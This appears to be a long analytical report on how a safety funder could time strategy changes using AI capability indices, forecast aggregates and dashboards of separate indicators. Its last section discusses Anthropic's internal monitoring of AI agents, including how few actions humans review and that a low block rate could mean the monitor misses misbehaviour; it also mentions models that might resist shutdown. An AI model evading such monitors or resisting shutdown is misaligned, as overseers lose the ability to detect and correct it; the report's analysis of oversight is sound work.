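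Suppose now that the easy benchmark is at 140 and the hard one at 160, and that a new model, Z, scores 85 percent on the first and 35 percent on the second. The easy benchmark alone implies a capability of 157.3, and the hard one alone implies 153.8. Such disagreements are normal, because every score contains some luck and every model has its own strengths. The 2025 paper settles them by least squares, choosing the capability that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. For Z that capability is 154.8, which gives predicted scores of 81 and 37 percent.

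The answer lies closer to the hard benchmark's estimate because that benchmark is more sensitive at Z's level. One extra point of capability adds 2.3 percentage points to Z's expected score on the hard benchmark and only 1.5 on the easy one. The weights in the index therefore come from the fit, without anyone assigning them.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so the method must estimate them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairs, and models like X linked the rest. They assumed that one number can describe a model, which they admit is a simplification, but the fit still predicted the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores.

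### Two fixed points

Benchmark results determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between models. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 points to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double every gap and halve every slope. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and unit, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its capability index using two well-known models, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 on this scale as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

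### What the uncertainty intervals mean

In November 2026 Epoch AI began calculating the index with Bayesian statistics, which give each model a range of plausible values and a probability for each part of that range. The published score is the average of the range, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

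Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change also allows direct comparisons between AI models. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 72 percent likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 percent likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

A model's interval is narrow when many of its scores are in the middle of the range. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows why with a toy model of the ECI. A system known only to have scored 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath has an estimated ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. If it scored 95 percent, the estimate is 176, give or take 4, because many levels of capability lead to nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

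The intervals are calculated with the formula and the list of benchmarks held fixed, so they leave out any error in those choices. Even small technical decisions can matter. The logistic curve never reaches 100 percent, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that score corresponds to a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 46 points for a score of 99 percent. Tim H (2026) reported within days of the change that this choice affects the results, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

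### A trigger based on level

The simplest way to use the index as a trigger is to choose a level, such as 180, and act when any model reaches it. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174. Since reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a model would reach 180 about five months after Fable 5.2. A funder that needed a year's lead time could set its trigger 14 points below the level that worried it, but it would have less than a year if progress sped up.

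This trigger needs careful wording, as does one set at a time horizon of eight hours. The funder must say whether the average estimate has to reach 180 or whether the model must have, for example, a 90 percent probability of being above it. The funder must also allow for revisions, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in, and a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The switch to Bayesian statistics moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. At the current pace of progress, a shift of that size would change the trigger date by less than a month.

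A new scale would do more damage, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed points. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, uses whatever score Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, but lets the person who settles the market adjust the scores if their meaning changes. That brings back the personal judgement that a fixed formula was supposed to remove. A funder could avoid some of this trouble by defining its level relative to named models. "One and a half times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet" means 180 today, and it would refer to the same capability after any change of units. It would not protect the funder if Epoch AI replaced many of the benchmarks.

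### A trigger based on slope

A funder could instead act when the index starts to rise faster. The *slope ratio* is the index's recent rate of increase divided by its earlier rate, and the trigger would fire when this ratio passed a set value, such as 2. The funder wouldn't need to decide which level of the index is dangerous. The choice of units wouldn't matter either, because doubling every score would double both rates and leave their ratio unchanged.

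Acceleration in AI progress matters to safety planners because it might be the first public sign that AI systems are speeding up the research that produces better AI. A single benchmark is a poor guide to acceleration. If models approach the maximum score on several benchmarks in quick succession, they may be improving faster, or the benchmarks may have been similar in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In a typical run they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then rose twice as fast, while the benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise to the results. They then estimated every model's capability from the scores alone and fitted two joined straight lines to the leading models,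 placing the join where the lines fit best. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a set value.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when every model accelerated. It detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise mattered far more, since raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

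The method also produced false positives. In simulations where progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate, and warn against treating a detection as conclusive.

A detection proves little by itself. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 5 percent chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and would want to pivot if it had. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise that probability only to about 12 percent. Under the cost rule, this is just enough to justify a pivot with a threshold of 10 percent, and far too low for one with a threshold of 50 percent.

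Real accelerations may also be harder to detect than simulated ones, because the simulations had one sudden change of speed and Ho and colleagues expect that a real acceleration might be gradual. The slope alone also can't be used to identify what caused an acceleration. Progress on the index sped up in April 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* connects with the rise of reasoning models. The newest part of the trend line is always based on very few models. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is "just one data point".

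### An index with chosen weights

The testing company Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index more simply. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for 25 percent, and the company publishes the weight of every evaluation. A test of changes to open-source software, for example, counts for 15 percent, so a 10-point gain on it adds 1.5 points to the index.

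Anyone can check this arithmetic or repeat it with different weights. A funder who worried mainly about automated AI research could give coding half the total weight. The company runs the same evaluations on each model, so it doesn't need to infer how hard each evaluation is. The drawback is that scores can be compared over a shorter period. When an evaluation becomes too easy for new models, the company has to replace it, and averages from before and after the change are then based on different tests. The index is already on its fifth version.

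The index also rewards something other than ability, since five percent of the total depends on how rarely a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59 percent of such cases, so it earned about 2 of those 5 points. A buyer would want to know this, but guessing less often would not make a model more able to automate research or break into a network.

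Claude Fable 5.2 led both indices in mid-November 2026. On the Intelligence Index, it was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (62), Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). The older GPT-6 Astra scored 57, two points below Opus 5.5, but judging by the ECI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to be the stronger model. If a trigger were set between two scores this close, which model set it off could depend on the index used.

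### What a score of 174 means

An obvious objection to the ECI is that a score of 174 is hard to picture, while a time horizon of eight hours refers to a day's work. Epoch AI concedes that the ECI's absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* raises a related worry, that the more tests an index merges, the harder it is to keep in mind what the index is supposed to measure.

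The formula can convert any ECI value back into the score that a model should get on each benchmark. By Epoch AI's figures for the two benchmarks in the table above, a model with an ECI of 174 should get about 91 percent on WeirdML and more than 99 percent on ARC-AGI. A single ECI value can cover very different scores. The medium setting of GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, has an ECI of 142, and it scored 78 percent on a mock version of a mathematics contest for American school students but 19 percent on FrontierMath.

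The index can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60 percent of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. For GPT-5, the line gives a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

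These conversions make the number easier to understand, but they only turn one set of test results into another. A high ECI score doesn't guarantee that a model can do real work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

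The ECI is even less closely tied to danger. No curve converts an ECI value into the chance that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or would resist being shut down. Someone would have to run tests such as Karnofsky's limit evals on models at different ECI levels to establish that link. Developers could then use the index as a simple screen to decide when to run the more demanding tests.

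Even as a screen, the index would miss some models. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and that field might be dangerous. This is less of a problem for hacking, because Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index that includes tests the general one leaves out.

A trigger based on the highest score would also not fire when an ability spreads without improving. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. Such attacks had previously required long expert work or special access to the most advanced models. When a cheaper model acquires such an ability, many more people can use it, but the highest ECI score does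 not change.

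## The case for forecast aggregates

An index describes models that exist today, but a funder whose projects take three years needs to know about models three years from now. Advocates of forecast aggregates, which pool many people's probability estimates, argue that people can look ahead and use evidence that doesn't fit into a formula.

Forecasters can use evidence that no benchmark records. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, did this in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update used how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and how much those companies earn, to estimate when AI would automate coding. Forecasters can also allow for things that might slow progress, such as a shortage of chips or a treaty.

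A forecast is also a probability, which the cost rule requires. Someone using an ECI of 174 or a time horizon of 27 hours must first guess what probability it implies. A 35 percent chance of an event before 2028 can be used in the rule directly, provided the event is the one that would warrant the pivot.

### Many people answering one question

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast an event and receive a score once the outcome is known. Its AGI question has nearly 2,000 responses, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. On a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates, and Metaculus averages the results. If one person gives an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 20 percent, the equally weighted average is 50 percent.

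Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, because some people made theirs years ago and never updated them. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 2,000 forecasters, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight. The aggregate can therefore respond quickly to news, but a few dozen people who arrive after an exciting launch can also move it a long way.

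Prediction markets combine forecasts by giving more influence to traders who stake more. People bet real money on Kalshi and play money on Manifold. If a contract trades at 30 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, the market's estimate is about 30 percent. Prices are less reliable for distant dates because a buyer's money is tied up until the contract settles. At 5 percent interest, even a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth only 61 cents today, so the price understates the probability unless the market pays interest.

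The averaging method can also matter. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of AGI by a certain date and another gives 50 percent. The ordinary average is 25.5 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. This method multiplies the odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 1) and takes the square root, which is equivalent to a probability of about 9 percent. A funder with a threshold of 10 percent would pivot only if it used the ordinary average. The gap is usually smaller with real forecasts. Atkinson combined an older set of AGI forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and got a 28 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a median of 2043, "pretty similar" to the figures from the original method.

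### Several questions in one display

Public dashboards often merge different questions. One from Goodheart Labs combines AGI forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a median of 2031. Building such a display requires turning each forecast into a probability for every year, choosing a weight for each question, averaging the probabilities, and finding the year in which the average passes 50 percent. A cruder display averages the forecasts' median dates.

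Suppose a display combines three questions about "AGI":

| What counts as AGI | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| An AI passes a set of exams and a conversation test | 2027 |
| An AI can do nearly any job that people do at a computer | 2030 |
| An AI can also do skilled physical work with a robot | 2036 |

The mean of the three forecasts is 2031, but each forecast is for a different event, and none of those events is predicted for 2031. A funder worried about automated AI research should use the 2030 forecast, and one worried about robot armies should use the 2036 forecast.

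The mean can also move in the wrong direction. If an AI passes the exams in 2027, that question closes and drops out of the display. The mean of the other two is 2033, so the displayed AGI date becomes two years later because AI reached a milestone. Equal weights can mislead too, since a site with two nearly identical questions gets counted twice.

Forecasting questions define AGI differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the AGI question required a system to pass a conversation test, score at least 600 on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, solve language puzzles and play an old video game. Forecasters expected a system to meet these requirements in 2036. The Metaculus question that 80,000 Hours cites also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

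Merging makes more sense when forecasts use different methods to date roughly the same event. In an older review, Epoch AI combined five models of AI timelines using weights based on its own judgement. It gave half the weight to Cotra's comparison of AI with the computing done by brains, which had a median of 2052, and 28 percent to a model with a median after 2100. The combined median was 2089. None of the five models gave that date, but it is a reasonable summary for someone who doesn't know which model to believe.

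### A median date or a probability by a date

A funder could change strategy when the median forecast date for AGI gets close enough, or when the probability of AGI by a certain date gets high enough. Under the cost rule, the probability is the better trigger. Suppose two forecasts both have a median of 2035, but one gives a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2028 and the other only 1 percent. A trigger based on the median would give the same result for both. A funder who must be ready by 2028, and whose threshold is 5 percent, should act on the first forecast but not the second.

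In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues that the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligent AI should be the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, rather than the median date. Colbourn puts the 10 percent date in 2026. One drawback is that a single year without AGI can't show whether 10 percent was too high.

Changes in a median are also hard to interpret. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, an average rise of about six points a year. If they all raised their probabilities by six points, the median would move about a year earlier. Where the curve is flatter, the same change of opinion would move the median much further. *Forecasting AGI* describes a Manifold curve that rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. People may also be tempted to treat the median as a deadline and abandon work that would produce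 results later, even though half the probability lies beyond that date.

A trigger with a fixed date has a weakness, because the chance of AGI by that date shrinks as the date approaches and AGI hasn't arrived. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027. By February 2026, they had moved the 25 percent date to 2029. A trigger set at "25 percent by 2027" would have fired and then switched off. A trigger set at "25 percent within the next three years" would have been close to firing both times. This moving window suits a funder who always needs the same lead time, while a fixed date suits a plan tied to an event such as an election.

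### How 80,000 Hours used the Metaculus forecast

In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its work towards AGI, which it believed could arrive by 2030. It cited the Metaculus forecast, among other things. At the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2031. Their median forecast had once been 50 years away.

One commenter on the announcement praised the organisation for doing something socially awkward because it thought it was right, but objected strongly to its use of this forecast. The commenter argued that a model could meet the Metaculus definition without being able to replace an office worker. The definition didn't test whether a model could complete tasks lasting days or weeks, or learn new tasks as fast as a person, and these were two of the main things models were bad at then. The commenter accepted that a system able to pass might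 be AGI, or only a year or two away from it, but thought this was a big assumption that the forecast couldn't establish.

80,000 Hours agreed that the Metaculus question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI". It had included the forecast mainly to show how far its own and other people's views had shifted. Internally it defined AGI as a system that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It knew the question didn't match this definition, because it required robotics and left out long-term planning, but it had found nothing closer on a public forecasting site. It also thought that AI could become strategically important before AGI, for instance by automating AI research. It asked the reader for a better forecast to cite, but the reader did not know of one.

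The reply is a fair defence of using the forecast to show a change in opinion. If the definition stays the same, a fall of several decades is evidence of such a change, even when the definition is poor. The reply does not justify using the forecast as a trigger, because a trigger depends on the forecast's level, and a 25 percent chance of a robot building a model car does not mean a 25 percent chance of what 80,000 Hours was worried about.

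The Metaculus forecast then moved the other way, and by February 2026 its 25 percent and 50 percent dates were both two years later. 80,000 Hours had not tied its strategy to a particular figure, so it did not have to decide whether to reverse a reorganisation that was less than a year old.

### Where the forecasts stand in 2026

The best-known forecasts of 2026 appear to disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different things:

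| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community, February | An AI meets four conditions, one of them involving robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP panel, April to May | An AI outperforms top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November | An AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

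LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters every month, according to LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Jason Lee's (2026) Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives LEAP's definition and median.

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding as LEAP's event, so anyone who gives the former a 35 percent chance before 2028 should give LEAP's event at least about the same chance, unless they expect AI to be very expensive. But the LEAP panel puts half of its probability after 2050. The dates of the forecasts also matter, since LEAP and Metaculus collected these answers before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs and before METR published its evidence of acceleration.

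*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied more on that METR report than on any other source. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All its forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then employ the best human researchers in the world.

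The forecasters extended recent trends in AI's judgement about research, in engineers' estimates of their own speed-up, and in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. These simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their more detailed model, and the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. They then used their judgement to set final forecasts.

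### How accurate forecasters have been

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
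| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

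The forecasters predicted most benchmarks well but did much worse on revenue and public concern. Many assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

This counts against the argument that forecasters add what formulas leave out. They did best when they could extend a steady trend, which a formula can also do, and worse on real-world effects and the danger a safety funder would care about most. Still, no benchmark index would have estimated those things at all, so a poor forecast may be the best guide available.

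Forecasts made since then have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for six months ahead generally came true in six to 18 months.

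The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had also given such a result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. But most forecasters were right that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

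The choice of forecasters seems to make a large difference. In August 2025, Todd, a LEAP panelist, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40 percent for the end of 2025, and were right. Most of these respondents were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. People with strong records of forecasting elections and wars did worse on this question than people who followed AI closely.

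Enthusiasts, however, can overestimate how fast AI will progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast in *AI 2027* were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised that estimate to 75 percent. A funder can't correct every forecast by moving its date earlier, because some groups underestimate the pace of progress and others overestimate it.

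AI systems now make forecasts too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought they could not compete with the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's summer comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

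Adding more bots made the team much worse. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so a large crowd can be less accurate than a small group chosen for its record. Good bots would let a funder update hundreds of forecasts every day at little cost. But these contests use questions that resolve soon, and success on them is only weak evidence that people or bots can predict when something unprecedented will happen.

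### Large revisions within weeks

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its timelines "haven't changed much" and that it was somewhat more confident in them. On 10 November, it published a sharp revision of them. A funder that had used the August forecast to plan the next three years would have had to start again after 12 weeks.

Forecasts should change when important evidence arrives, so a large revision is a fault only if it was predictable. If forecasters now say 20 percent but are sure they will say 40 percent in three months, they should say 40 percent today. The November evidence surprised the AI Futures Project. Even in the most aggressive version of its model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by then was less than 4 percent.

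But that factor comes from one rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At the low end, with the same share of the acceleration due to AI, the factor would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7. A downward correction could move the forecasts later again.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked the dates by which three *AI 2027* authors expected an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineers. All three dates moved later during 2025, and two moved earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A trigger set at "before 2029" would have fired then, and it might well have fired and been reversed the year before.

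A funder can reduce such reversals by waiting until a forecast has stayed above the threshold for two quarters, or by cancelling a pivot only if the forecast falls below a second, lower threshold. But if AI that can replace the best researchers is coming in 2027, waiting two quarters could use up half of the remaining lead time.

### Forecasters who read the same charts

Agreement among four forecasts is less convincing if they all rest on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict automated coding, and its November revision depended mainly on another METR report. LEAP also asks its panel to predict METR's time horizons. If METR made a serious mistake, several of these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the error.

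Todd gives an example of a shared mistake. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low.

Forecasters also influence one another. FutureSearch's forecasters met Kokotajlo and Lifland to study the models behind *AI 2027*, and during 2025 the *AI 2027* team drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates. An outsider can't easily tell whether they had heard good arguments or each group felt safer close to the other. Metaculus shows its users the community forecast, and 80,000 Hours sends that forecast to many people who might later make their own forecasts.

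The people who answer such surveys also tend to be alike. The AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters of them saw a more than 10 percent chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A safety funder who consults this group will mostly hear from people who share its worries.

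### Questions that resolve too late

People normally learn whom to trust by checking old forecasts, but a forecast of AGI in 2050 can't be checked for 24 years. Forecasters can be scored on short-range questions, and a funder could give more weight to those who do well. But Epoch AI's results suggest that these scores won't settle the biggest disagreement, because respondents who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

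People can agree about what benchmark scores to expect and disagree about what those scores imply for AI progress. Lifland and Ege Erdil might both expect a model to score 90 percent on a coding test, while only Lifland thinks that this brings automated research much closer. To separate their views, a question has to be about the link between test scores and automated research. "Will an AI company cut its research staff by half before 2028 while its models keep improving at the same rate?" would be more useful than another question about test scores.

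Some forecasts can't be checked even when their date arrives. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends with the prediction "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report did grade its ten predictions from the previous year, and found two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is much easier to test, because the project defines its milestones and expects a superhuman AI researcher within about a year. If none has appeared by the end of 2027, and companies have not deliberately slowed down, the project will have to explain why. But if the forecast is right, a funder that waits until then to decide whether to trust it will have no lead time.

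## The case for a dashboard judged by people

A composite index and a forecast aggregate both produce a single number. Advocates of a dashboard would keep the indicators separate, because different kinds of indicator often conflict, and merging them hides that conflict, which is itself evidence.

Total revenue, for example, can appear to accelerate when a faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total has risen.

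Suppose one company earns 10 units and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 units to 40, then 190, then 1,270, so its yearly growth rises from 3.6-fold to 6.7-fold even though neither company has sped up. Someone looking at a separate line for each company would see this at once, and could ask the more useful question of whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold now that it is large.

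### Newman's signs of fast progress

In January 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025), which lists signs that the public could watch for. He drew them from comparing two scenarios. In the slow one, AI gets very good at neatly packaged problems with clear answers, but such problems make up only part of people's jobs. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and the world is otherwise recognisable. In the fast one, AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. AGI, which Newman defines as AI that can cheaply replace people in over 95 percent of economic activity, could then arrive within several years, though this is unlikely before the end of 2028.

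Newman expected the fast scenario to bring major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026". Some of the best evidence about the current state of these signs comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that in 15 months, models went from reproducing about 20 percent of the published results in the CORE-Bench test to reproducing nearly all of them.

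| Newman's sign of fast progress | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman results in very hard mathematics | Met. An AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| The same skill on tasks without clear right answers | Weak. METR's staff found none of the AI tests that models designed useful |
| Agents that pursue goals for hours in open settings | Met at Anthropic |
| Fewer silly mistakes | Mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses in 59 percent of cases where it doesn't know a fact |
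| Use well beyond early adopters | Unclear. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment |
| A breakthrough that lets models keep learning | Patel, for one, thinks that models still lack basic abilities to learn |

The separate rows suggest that AI is far ahead in research with checkable answers and has changed the wider economy much less. Averaging a mark for each row would hide this difference and suggest middling progress. Newman argued that slow adoption caused by regulation or inertia would not count as evidence against fast progress, provided it did not hold up AI development itself. Once AI became strong enough, people would have good reason to get round the barriers. On that reading, a funder worried about automated AI research should give the economic rows little weight, while one preparing for mass unemployment should give them a lot.

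### Artificial canaries

Newman's list doesn't show which signs should come first, so it gives little idea of lead time. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to work out the order in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They called their warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air.

The method starts with interviews in which experts name capabilities that AI would need before it could have some large effect. The experts then draw a map together, with an arrow from one capability to another wherever progress on the first would help bring about the second. A capability with many outgoing arrows is a *canary*, because progress on it should lead to progress on many others. One example from their map of the route to human-level AI is flexible memory, the ability to store information and later retrieve and update it.

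Suppose experts draw a map with arrows from flexible memory to three other abilities: managing a long project, learning a new job and running a series of experiments. A jump in memory would then be an early warning of all three. An average of the four abilities would give no such warning, because it would rise by the same amount whichever of them improved. With the map, a funder would also know to check the three abilities more often after the jump.

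The method's weakness is that experts may draw the wrong arrows. Many people in 2025 would have drawn one from "keeps learning from experience" to "solves famous open problems". AI then solved such problems without that ability, so a funder waiting for it as the canary would have had no warning. Newman had allowed for this too, noting that speed, breadth of knowledge and the ability to make a thousand attempts might compensate for missing skills. Cremer and Whittlestone offered their maps as illustrations of the method. Anyone using one as a trigger would need to redraw it whenever AI advanced in an unexpected way.

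### Three measurements from inside Anthropic

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI is speeding up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published some figures that bear on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measurements side by side and does not combine them. Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), sets out the values and what outsiders would need in order to check them:

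| Measurement | Definition | Published value | What an outside check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research work done at each level of automation | August: Claude leads 26%, at least collaborates on over 90%, and does 0% fully autonomously | A common method, and a test of the AI model that grades the work |
| Oversight of agents | Share of agent actions that pass through a monitor, speed of review, and share blocked | August: 100% monitored, 0.002% blocked, about 50 human reviews a week | The monitor's success rate on known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to evade it |
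| Allocation of compute | Share of computing power that goes to safety research | 13–20 July: 6% of the compute for AI research, and 12% of the part used in AI-led research | Published category definitions, and a repeat of the sorting on a random sample |

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the company's reasons for choosing its metrics. If AI leads more of the research, people may lose track of how dangerous the resulting models are. Agents now hand out dozens of tasks to other agents, which makes them harder to supervise. A developer's use of compute shows its priorities, and compute is one of the easiest inputs to verify.

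These figures make a good case for separate display, because each changes how we should read the others. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, so 50 human reviews a week means that people look at almost nothing the agents do. A block rate of 0.002 percent, or one action in 50,000, could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. An index that treated a low block rate as a sign of safety would show improvement if the monitor got worse.

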